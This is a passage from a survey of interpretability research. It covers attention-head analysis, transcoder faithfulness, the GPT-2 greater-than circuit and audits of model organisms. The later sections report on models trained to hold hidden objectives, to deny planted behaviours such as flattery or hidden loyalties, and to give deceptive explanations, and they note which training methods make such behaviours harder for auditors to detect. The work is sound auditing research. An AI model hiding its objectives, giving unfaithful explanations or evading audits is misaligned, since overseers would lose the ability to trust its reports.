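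The important heads matched features on the second "Aunt" with features on "Sally" that marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "Sally" features from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of the model's heads for this. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads, so those heads had probably been compensating, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small.

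On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option where "correct answer" features were active, which was 1945. The researchers confirmed this by moving those features from one option to another. But they could not establish how the model marked 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from the question.

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the new graphs, one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No". The same heads responded in the same way when the question was whether 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found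 no clear evidence of this.

To separate the heads' contributions, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, effects that pass through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also explains the score for only one position at a time. A head's attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the other positions, and researchers still have to look for this competition between positions by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a related approach, splitting attention scores into contributions from features and measuring how much of each score remains unexplained.

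An explanation from one prompt may also describe only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined heads in the same Claude model across a broad range of text. The head that selects multiple-choice answers was also active in dialogues and sentiment classification, apparently because it finds whatever content is about to be repeated. Another head connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Feature pairs on single examples suggested that it did so for any year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

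One of the heads they found performs induction on rhyming sounds instead of repeated words. From the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break, which helps the model end a line once it has rhymed. This does not explain how the candidate rhymes in the carrot poem became active at the line break.

Luger and colleagues say that attention layers still have no real counterpart to the transcoder. One of the closest attempts is Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces a layer's heads with many more, simpler heads, only a few of which are active on each token (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, 2025). The research group OpenMOSS has combined Lorsa with transcoders, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers a version of the Dallas graph made this way for Qwen3-1.7B. Luger and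 colleagues object that such methods split a single behaviour like induction across many units, and that the rule for where each unit attends is still hard to interpret.

### Paths the model may not use

Even a graph with few error nodes can be wrong, because a transcoder is trained to match the outputs of the MLP layers and may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case in the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder compressed the repeated "Copenhagen" features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

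They also made the same changes to the adjusted replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a short step in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

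*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the problem on a small logical network whose real circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers, and the usual penalty on active features can encourage this. Suppose a network checks whether A and B are both true, and a later layer combines that result with C. A transcoder can learn one early feature that detects A, B and C together and writes directly to the later layer. The transcoder would still reproduce the result for A and B, but nothing later in the graph would depend on that result.

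The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph could therefore be a shortcut that exists only in the transcoder. The evidence for the step through "Texas" is stronger, because changing that step changed the real model's answer.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic has not released its weights. They can apply the method to open models of up to 14 billion parameters with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), software that builds a graph from a single prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the case studies by Lindsey and colleagues using a model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, and reports analogous results. Because neurons are part of the original model, this agreement makes it less likely that the mechanism in that case was an artefact of the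 transcoder.

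## Greater-than in GPT-2 studied both ways

GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Researchers have studied this behaviour both by patching, with prompts and a metric designed for it, and by building an attribution graph. Comparing the two accounts shows what each method finds and misses.

### The circuit traced by patching

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) filled one sentence template with 120 nouns, such as "war" and "dynasty", and many different start years. Their main score was the total probability GPT-2 gave to two-digit numbers above the start year minus the total it gave to the rest. If later years get 85% and the others get 5%, the score is 80%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

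Hanna and colleagues used path patching to test every attention head and MLP layer. In the altered prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, so patching it raises the probability of wrong answers from 02 to 32. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output.

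MLP layers cannot read earlier tokens, so something had to bring them the start year. Further sweeps showed that head 9.1 feeds MLP 9, while heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 feed MLP 8. (Two figure captions in the paper name heads 7.11 and 8.10 instead, probably by mistake.)

The researchers then converted each component's output into vocabulary scores. When the start year is 1732, the heads raise the score of "32" more than that of any other token. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after 32, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 years after 32, which limits the predicted length of the war. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct connection to the output lowered performance by 14%, but patching its routes through other MLPs lowered it by 39%.

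To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues replaced the signals on every connection outside it with signals from altered prompts. The model still scored 72.7%, about 89% of its normal score. When they replaced only the signals inside the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones. This is strong evidence that the circuit matters, although Shi and colleagues later removed about half of its connections with little loss in performance. Researchers have since used the circuit as the correct answer when testing search programs such as ACDC.

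Hanna and colleagues also examined the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because a neuron always changes the scores of the possible answers in the same proportions, and the prompt only affects the size of those changes. Several neurons can compute it together. In a made-up example, one neuron raises the scores of all years above 30, and another lowers the scores of all years below 60. If only the first fires for a start year of 30 and both fire for 60, the cutoff moves with the start year. In MLP 10, the combined effect of the ten most important neurons was a rough version of greater-than.

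The researchers could not establish how the MLPs determine which numbers are larger. In the activations, the start years lie in numerical order along a curve, which suggests that the model uses their positions to compare them. But ablating the directions that show this order changed performance very little. Erasing all linearly decodable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%.

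The circuit also explains some of the model's errors. A prompt such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" calls for an earlier year, but GPT-2 uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. The circuit would help with "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model uses other components and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues therefore place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. They could not rule out that the MLPs work as a lookup table that stores a memorised set of later years for each start year.

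### From neurons to features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, studied the same task using a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. They traced a single prompt and found important features in MLP 10 that received their input through head 9.1, which agrees with the earlier study. The features whose activations varied most across 100 start years responded to years in certain ranges and promoted the years that followed.

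They then kept only the most variable features or neurons in the layer and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the behaviour than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, perhaps because it promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model, so its simpler description of the layer was somewhat less accurate.

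### Goodfire's attribution graph

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method of Ameisen and colleagues to the same behaviour. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, trained on 100 million tokens of web text. About 79 features were active at a time. The transcoder's token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that the replacement model's prediction matched GPT-2's for that share of tokens.

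Goodfire built one graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the 16 features most strongly connected to each of the ten highest-scoring answers. It then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, as Hanna and colleagues had done for neurons.

In the graph, many features on the last two digits of "1711" feed into features at the end of the prompt, mostly in later layers. This broadly matches the hand-traced route. The individual features are less tidy, as these five examples show.

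| Start years for which the feature matters | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Nearly all, with little variation | Raises numbers above about 12, especially those above 60 |
| 06 to 14 | Raises numbers from about 10 to 30 and lowers larger ones |
| 11 only | Raises numbers around 11 |
| Below 27 | Raises small numbers and lowers larger ones |
| Odd years | Raises even numbers and lowers odd ones |

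The first feature promotes 62 even when the start year is 90, so it promotes large numbers without comparing them to the start year. But in the passages that activate it most, which are full of dates, it responds to the later years, including one in Roman numerals. Someone who labelled it from those passages alone would probably have called it a greater-than feature. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch, but suggests that calculating each feature's effect separately may miss how features interact.

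The feature for odd and even numbers was more surprising. It ranked sixth among 146 features for the answer "20", and it also responds to words that come before the second half of a contrast, such as "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites, but reports no experiment that changes this feature, or any of the others, and measures how GPT-2 responds.

### Comparing the two accounts

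| | Hanna and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Attention heads, MLP layers and the neurons in MLP 10 | Transcoder features at the last token |
| Evidence | Path patching, then tests of the circuit alone and the model without it | Connections in one graph, calculated effects on each answer, and passages that activate each feature |
| Human effort | Designing prompts and a metric, running a new sweep at each stage, and interpreting the components | Training the transcoder, then interpreting and selecting features by hand |
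| Findings | Seven heads carry the start year and MLPs 8–11 favour later years | Features for large numbers, narrow ranges of start years, even numbers and multiples of 5 |
| Omissions | How the MLPs order numbers, how the noun affects the answer, and what decides between two later years | Which heads carry the start year, how the noun affects the answer, and whether changing the features changes GPT-2's output |

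Some of these differences come from what the researchers measured. Hanna and colleagues added up the probability of all later years, so their score does not change when a component only moves probability from one later year to another. For example, if the start year is 1711, moving five percentage points from 21 to 20 has no effect on the score. Goodfire traced individual answers, for which a preference for even numbers can matter. The even-number feature may therefore help determine which year GPT-2 predicts, even though it does not help the model predict a year later than the start year.

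Neither account explains how the noun affects the answer. GPT-2 may well predict a longer duration for a dynasty than for a trip, but the altered prompts kept the noun the same, so patching could not reveal its effect. Goodfire suggests tracing the noun's influence with an attribution graph, but limited its own feature analysis to the last token.

The narrow features don't settle the question that Hanna and colleagues left open, even though they look like entries in a lookup table. In an August 2025 post by Anthropic, Goodfire and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues argue that the narrowness is probably a product of the transcoder, whose training does not reward it for preserving the way the model arranges numbers. Where the model represents numbers along a smooth curve, the transcoder may learn a separate feature for each short stretch. A graph for one prompt also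 shows only how the model handles 1711, not start years in general. Goodfire thinks combining several prompts might remove irrelevant features and produce a cleaner circuit.

Goodfire says the transcoder revealed relevant structure "out of the box", without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. That fairly describes how it found the features, since it ranked them using only the graph. Interpreting them depended much more on prior knowledge. Goodfire already knew that the cutoff should follow the start year, so it varied the start year and then hand-picked features with clear or interesting interpretations. A researcher with only the 1711 graph could have seen that the start year influenced features that promote larger numbers, but would have found it hard to tell whether the model compares numbers or simply promotes those above 12.

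Dunefsky and colleagues used blind case studies to limit the influence of prior knowledge. They picked random transcoder features in GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what activated them without reading the input text. In one case, the circuit suggested a semicolon after an opening bracket, a surname and a year. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, and reading the text confirmed it. A blind test on greater-than would better show whether someone could discover the mechanism from a graph.

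Even a successful blind test would not show which method works better on other behaviours or in larger models. Greater-than has about 100 possible answers, and anyone can tell which are correct. Goodfire also chose it because the circuit relies heavily on MLP layers, which transcoders imitate. A behaviour that depended mostly on where the model attends would be a harder test for attribution graphs. There are few other cases to compare, since *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) names only four applications of cross-layer transcoders beyond Anthropic's original work.

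It is also unclear whether another transcoder trained on GPT-2 would produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, but none for GPT-2. In the later layers, many features closely matched single neurons, and these features accounted for roughly half of all feature activations. They also tended to recur across training runs, while the other features varied more. Checking Goodfire's features against the neurons in MLP 10 would show whether the two greater-than studies had partly found the same units, and which features were likely to recur after retraining.

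### A failed attempt on familiar phrases

Members of another project tried to explain how GPT-2 Small completes five familiar phrases, but concluded that they had failed. They used sparse autoencoders to find features at successive points in the model, then used gradients to estimate how the features affected one another. They reasoned that if the resulting circuit explained a prediction, the most influential feature just before the output should make sense.

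For "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the", that feature favoured the model's top answers, which were a closing bracket and "question". For the other three phrases, it did not clearly identify the top answer. GPT-2 gave "Again" a probability of 95% after "Make America Great", for instance, but the feature favoured capitalised transition words in general. Tracing further back did not help even in the two better cases, because the strongest inputs were features with no clear meaning and a feature for casual exclamations. Two of these inputs appeared in both cases.

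The project's members blame the separate approximations used at each point in the model. They think researchers cannot link these into a full explanation and need an approximation that spans several layers, such as a cross-layer transcoder. They may be right, but they did not try one on the same phrases. Dunefsky and colleagues had obtained a readable account of greater-than from single-layer transcoders in the same model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that cross-layer transcoders generally worked better than single-layer ones on GPT-2, but not dramatically.

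The phrases may have been part of the problem, because a fixed phrase such as "Make America Great" has no obvious part to vary. In the greater-than studies, by contrast, researchers could change the start year and see which features responded.

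## Audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor may not know which behaviour to look for, whereas the work on greater-than started from a known behaviour in GPT-2 and investigated how the model produced it. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. They then see whether an auditor who does not know about the behaviour can find it.

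### The blind auditing game

In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks gave a language model a hidden objective: to please reward models, which score answers during training. Teams then ran an open-ended search for the objective, without knowing what it was. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams found it by inspecting which sparse autoencoder features were active, one of several techniques used in the exercise.

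Marks's group also used black-box techniques that later studies adopted. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Both may reveal information that the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the hidden goal planted in a model when they built attribution graphs for it. The graphs could therefore help explain how the goal worked, but they could not show whether an auditor would have discovered the goal from a graph.

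### AuditBench

One hidden objective is too few to compare auditing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or hiding a geopolitical loyalty. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways to plant it and two ways to stop the model from admitting it.

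The researchers planted behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. Many of the resulting models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. For half of the models, they used a training method that also penalised the original confessions, and these models revealed less.

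The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. The agent did 16 runs for each model and configuration. In each run, it submitted ten guesses after 25,000 tokens, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses was right.

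| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts, with raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts, with the model writing the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts, with the start of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent and returned all the replies. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from trying many different prompts. The gain also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much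 less on models trained on conversations.

The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder; the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into vocabulary scores; an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; and two methods that steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. Averaged over the five tools, success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but stayed at about 34% on conversation-trained models. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

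The sparse autoencoder tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each token in one layer, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Because the prompts were few and general, the tool could easily miss a behaviour that appears only when a user mentions a particular subject.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent did not always benefit from useful evidence. It sometimes underused a tool, or failed to separate signal from noise or form the right hypothesis from what it saw. The poor result for sparse autoencoders therefore partly reflects the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5, and an experienced person might get more from the same features, as the teams in the blind game did.

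AuditBench tests feature scans and steering but no method for finding circuits, so an auditor cannot learn from it whether automated circuit discovery or an attribution graph would have done better.

### Controlling for what the model says about itself

If an auditor can get a model to describe its own behaviour, a white-box tool may seem useful even if it only helps the auditor ask better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and controls for it by training some models to explain themselves honestly, others falsely and others not at all.

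Each model makes a yes-or-no decision from ten labelled pieces of information, which the paper calls fields. In one scenario, the fields describe a car, including its brand, colour, condition, miles per gallon and price, and the model decides whether to buy it. The other scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a safety policy. Half the fields have two possible values and the rest are numbers.

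The correct answer follows a decision tree, a series of tests on the fields. In a made-up example with two fields, the first test is whether the car is new or used. The answer is then yes for a used car priced below $40,000 or a new car priced below $60,000. The planted trees use between one and four fields. A tree with four fields contains 15 tests, so it is much harder to recover than a tree with one.

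For every combination of scenario, number of fields and type of explanation, the researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma-2 2B, each with its own random tree. This makes 720 models. Each had to answer correctly on at least 95% of a test set. The three types of explanation worked as follows:

- Faithful: the model learned to add a reason that names the fields and conditions behind its answer.
- None: the model learned only to answer yes or no.
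- Unfaithful: the model learned to give the right answer with a reason from a different tree, which used none of the same fields.

An auditing agent then received ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one tool's output on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that seemed to fit, and GPT-4.1 used that rule to predict the model's answers on 90 other inputs. Since the procedure was the same for every tool, differences in accuracy should reflect what each tool's output added.

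Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten questions and answers, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. The gain in the best achievable accuracy satisfies

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already has the rest. If W only repeats what the model has already explained, I is zero and so is the gain. A gain of 5 percentage points needs an I of at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, which is very little information, so the limit rules out gains only when the tool adds almost nothing. It also applies only to the best possible predictor. A real agent that makes poor use of the ten answers could still benefit from a tool that repeats them in a clearer form.

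### Results with and without explanations

These are the average accuracies, with 90% margins of error of around 2 points for most entries.

| What the auditor received besides the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
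| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The auditor obtained the explanation by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. Honest explanations helped the auditor at least as much as any white-box tool did. With deceptive explanations, the auditor was slightly less accurate than with the ten answers alone and named fields from the false rule more often than chance would predict.

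Relevance patching beat plain queries in all three conditions, by 4.7 points when there was no explanation. According to the paper, white-box tools not based on gradients stayed within about 1 point of plain queries, but circuit tracing scored 1.7 points lower when there was no explanation and 2.3 points lower when the explanations were faithful. Differences this small could be noise, but there is no sign that circuit tracing helped.

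Accuracy on new inputs depends on finding both the fields that matter and the conditions on them. F1 measures only the first task, combining the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named. With no explanation, relevance patching had an F1 of 78.4%, plain queries 61.6% and circuit tracing 60.2%. On trees with four fields, relevance patching was 22.7 points ahead of plain queries on F1 but only 3.6 points ahead on accuracy. It still identified many of the right fields, but ten examples were too few to work out 15 tests. Finding the field may be more valuable than finding the conditions for an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decision depends on, say, the level of oversight.

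Relevance patching also had a larger advantage over plain queries when the auditor had less data. With three answers instead of ten, it led by about 10 points if the model gave no explanation or a false one.

### The value of knowing the form of the rule

One baseline used neither a language model nor activations. A program generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with any of the ten answers, and let the rest vote on each new input. The baseline scored 77.1% when the models gave no explanation, compared with 75.0% for the language-model auditor with the same ten answers. It also beat the auditor by 3.3 and 3.5 points in the other two conditions, and with unfaithful explanations it nearly equalled relevance patching.

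The program did better partly because it started with the correct assumption that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know. This assumption does not explain the whole gain, because the program also checked its candidates against the data far more systematically than a language model is likely to. It scored 68.0% on finding the right fields, well below relevance patching.

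This result gives only limited support to targeted search. The program's hypothesis was about the form of the behaviour, and the test did not depend on how the model computed it. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models contain anything resembling a decision tree. Nobody tested a mechanism template on Pando, such as one that looks for heads that attend to the relevant fields.

### Relevance patching

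Ordinary gradients measure how much a small change in each input token would change the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". As with attribution patching, they can miss an input that matters if the response to it is flat. For example, if a unit's output has levelled off at 1 when its input is 2, the slope is 0 and so is the input's attribution.

Relevance patching also works backwards from the output, but it replaces some of the slopes with rules for sharing out credit. For a non-linear unit, it uses the ratio of output to input. Here the input gets 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole output. Where two values are multiplied together, each gets half the credit. If the values are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its slope would give 6 to each, or 12 in total, although the product is only 6. The half rule gives them 3 each. It also treats attention weights and the scaling factors in layer normalisation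 as fixed numbers, so credit does not flow through them.

Relevance patching was proposed as a method for finding circuits, but in Pando it only scored the input. The tool summed the token scores for each field and gave the auditor the totals. One model, for example, answered yes for every used car. For a white 2016 BMW, relevance patching scored the car's condition at 7.85, its price at 6.82 and its year at 4.80, while colour came last at 0.91. Condition, the correct field, ranked first by a small margin, so the auditor also had to compare scores across the ten inputs. The scores do not show which components used the car's condition, so an auditor would need further analysis to find the circuit.

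### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools' scores measured. They used the 80 car-purchase models that gave no explanations and turned each tool's output into one score per field, keeping only the five fields with two possible values. They calculated how much of the variation in those scores came from which field was scored, its value, and whether the field belonged to the planted rule.

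| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Ordinary gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The second and third columns show what each factor adds to the ones before it. A useful score should depend mainly on the last factor. The logit lens gave some fields high scores and others low scores whether or not the model used them. Sparse autoencoder features had a similar problem. Under the ranking that favours rare features, an average of 123 active features had descriptions mentioning a car's condition when condition was in the rule, compared with 110 when it was not. Colour scored zero in both cases. An auditor reading these descriptions learns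 that the prompt is about a car and its condition, which was already obvious.

Ranking features by their gradients removed this bias, but the ranking contained almost no information about the rule. The ordinary gradient did contain such information, so expressing the gradient in terms of features apparently lost it.

The analysis depends on how the researchers turned each tool's output into a number. For the logit lens, they used the score of the field's name in the vocabulary. For sparse autoencoders, they counted or added up features whose descriptions mentioned the field. These measures could miss useful evidence in a tool's output, but the auditor read the full output of the main tools and did not do better with it.

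The variance analysis also leaves out circuit tracing, so it cannot explain why that tool did badly, but there are several possible reasons. The graphs were so large that the researchers kept only features related to the fields and cut each output to about 200,000 tokens. A language model then interpreted the graphs without grouping features or testing anything by intervention, both of which Lindsey and colleagues relied on. The transcoders came from a published collection for the original Gemma model and may have fitted the retrained models poorly. Zhong and colleagues mixed general text into the training to reduce this kind of mismatch. This did not help sparse autoencoders, but the published comparison does not include circuit tracing.

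Pando planted its rules by training only the query and value weights in the attention heads, so part of a planted rule may work by directing attention to the relevant field. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not explain that part. Pando is therefore stronger evidence against giving a language model raw attribution graphs than against circuit tracing by a researcher who can run further experiments.

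The researchers also asked a coding agent, Claude Code, to design a better auditor. The agent tried 78 versions over about 25 hours, including some that used attention weights or used sparse autoencoder features in different ways. Its best version combined relevance patching with the model's own continuation and a more careful procedure for checking candidate rules. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.7% on car purchases and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the other two scenarios. The agent found no new source of information as useful as the gradients.

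### Simpler rules and damaged models

Pando's models are less uniform than their labels suggest. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) examined the 80 car-purchase models trained without explanations. The planted trees have random answers at the ends of their branches, so a test has no effect when both of its outcomes happen to lead to the same answer. Of the 20 rules with two fields, 10 gave the same answers as a one-field rule on all 100 audit inputs, as did 2 of the 20 rules with three fields.

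This affects how to read the averages, because a supposedly complex rule may have been easy to find, and all the tools did better on rules that one field could nearly reproduce. It also largely explains why auditors seemed to do better on models that had kept more of their general ability. Simpler rules were easier to guess and also did less damage to the model in training. The same pattern appeared for the auditor that saw only the ten answers, which the model's general ability could not have helped, and it largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for how simple the rules were.

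Individual audits were also unreliable. Wang, Bau and Wallace ran the relevance-patching auditor five times on a model with a rule that used miles per gallon, interior and horsepower. The auditor never found the full rule, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. In one run it proposed that the model outputs yes when an odd number of three conditions hold. On a model with a one-field rule, all five runs were perfect. Averaging over hundreds of models reduces this noise in a benchmark, but someone auditing a single model would need to repeat the audit to notice it.

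The original training also had side effects. The researchers asked a language model to distinguish each trained model's step-by-step reasoning on school maths problems from that of the unmodified Gemma. It succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then planted the same 80 rules by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of a single target answer. The language model could distinguish these models from Gemma only 53–58% of the time, and their general conversation had also degraded less.

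Some of Pando's silent models may therefore be silent because training damaged their ability to converse. One released model, for example, wrote nothing after "yes, because". Such damage makes questioning a model look less useful than it might be if the model still conversed normally, but it does not invalidate the comparison between white-box tools.

Retraining also affected how well some tools worked. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general ability, and changes in the four measures of side effects accounted for 25% of the variation in its improvement beyond what the depth of the tree explained. For circuit tracing they accounted for 16%, but leaving out a single model could make that result statistically insignificant. For the other seven tools, no relationship was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These are correlations,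 so they do not prove that restoring a model's abilities makes its activations easier to read.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. They planted three harmless behaviours, each in several ways, in OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects. They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that most versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often when a prompt called for it. This made it less likely that differences in how easily a tool found the behaviour came from how strongly the model showed it.

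The differences were still large, and the ranking of the training methods varied with the behaviour, tool and model. In the version intended to be most realistic, the researchers altered part of the preference data that OLMo's developers had used and then repeated that stage of training. For activation oracles and steering, this version was usually the hardest or second hardest to interpret. The results also changed when the researchers produced the training data differently but kept the behaviour, training method and frequency the same.

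The largest drop in detection came when Szablewski and colleagues added another step, training an untouched model from the other family on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in these second-generation ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are unnatural in style and leave traces that the tools can detect. A second-generation model learns from answers that sound more like ordinary conversation.

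Mixing in unrelated data is a common way to make a planted behaviour harder to detect, but it did not work reliably in eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo. It substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four.

The strongest results generally required comparing the model with the original that the researchers had modified, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have. The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because they gave so little valid signal, and did not test any circuit method.

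The two studies of training disagree about whether more realistic training makes audits harder, so results on the usual models cannot be assumed to be an upper limit on how well audits work. Wang, Bau and Wallace reanalysed 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens, applied without the original model for comparison, worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. Most of this correlation came from the training method, because models trained on preferences kept more ability and the logit lens also worked better on them. But preference training built into OLMo's own pipeline had produced some of the hardest cases for activation oracles and steering.

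They also planted demographic biases in medical question-answering models. The Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers, revealed more about a racial bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that had kept more conversational ability. Across 163 models, black-box audits succeeded most on those that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, so the problem Pando was designed to control arises even when nobody has trained the models' explanations.

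### Behaviours nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts and had another language model look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each case by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

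In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the input names rather than the arithmetic.

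The researchers used the edits to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 points or less.

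None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had an AI agent spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help either. The tools affected individual predictions, for example by revealing that a model had memorised an association, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped it.

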